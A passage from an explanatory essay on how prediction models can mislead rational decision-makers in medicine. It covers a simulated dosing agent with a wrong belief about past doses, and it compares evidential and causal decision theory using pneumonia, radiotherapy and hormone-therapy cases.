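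Suppose the first world is real, and a patient with x = 1 arrives. The agent can give a dose of 1 or 0. Its initial estimate of the effect averages 1, so without the model it gives the dose, and the expected outcome is 2. But the agent is wrongly certain that past doses averaged −1, so when the model predicts 2, it concludes that the effect must be −1. It withholds the dose, and the expected outcome falls to 1. Telling the agent the true average of past doses would correct the mistake.

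A prediction can help or harm the same rational agent, depending on which of its beliefs is wrong. Nyberg and colleagues suggest asking doctors what they believe about a model's training data before they use it, simulating their choices, and correcting the beliefs that lead to harm. Real doctors don't update their beliefs exactly as the simulated agent does, and the simulations don't measure how often doctors hold the harmful beliefs.

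### The rule, the data or the model

The pneumonia plan and the radiotherapy centre both choose by P(outcome | patient), which is a mistake in the decision rule. Neither EDT nor CDT allows this. With the survival rates in the radiotherapy example, either would treat the fast-growing tumours.

But the centre didn't have those rates. It had treated everyone, so neither an EDT agent nor a CDT agent would have had data on untreated patients. Missing data also caused the mistake about hormones. Doctors were right to ask whether hormones prevent heart disease, but many studies lacked data on women's social position or on what happened just after they started treatment. A CDT agent who believed those studies would have prescribed hormones too.

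The 2-Step agent has a sound rule and the right causal diagram, but it fails because it has a wrong belief about the past. Its prior doesn't always exclude the truth. In the main simulation, the prior has a grain of truth because it gives every average dose some probability, but the agent can't tell from a single prediction whether past doses were high or the treatment is weak.

None of these failures depends on the dispute between EDT and CDT. They would depend on it only if a doctor's choice carried information about the patient that the doctor hadn't already taken into account, as in the earlier case of doctors who prescribe an expensive drug mainly to wealthier patients. Missing data was also the obstacle in the exchange about HAART.
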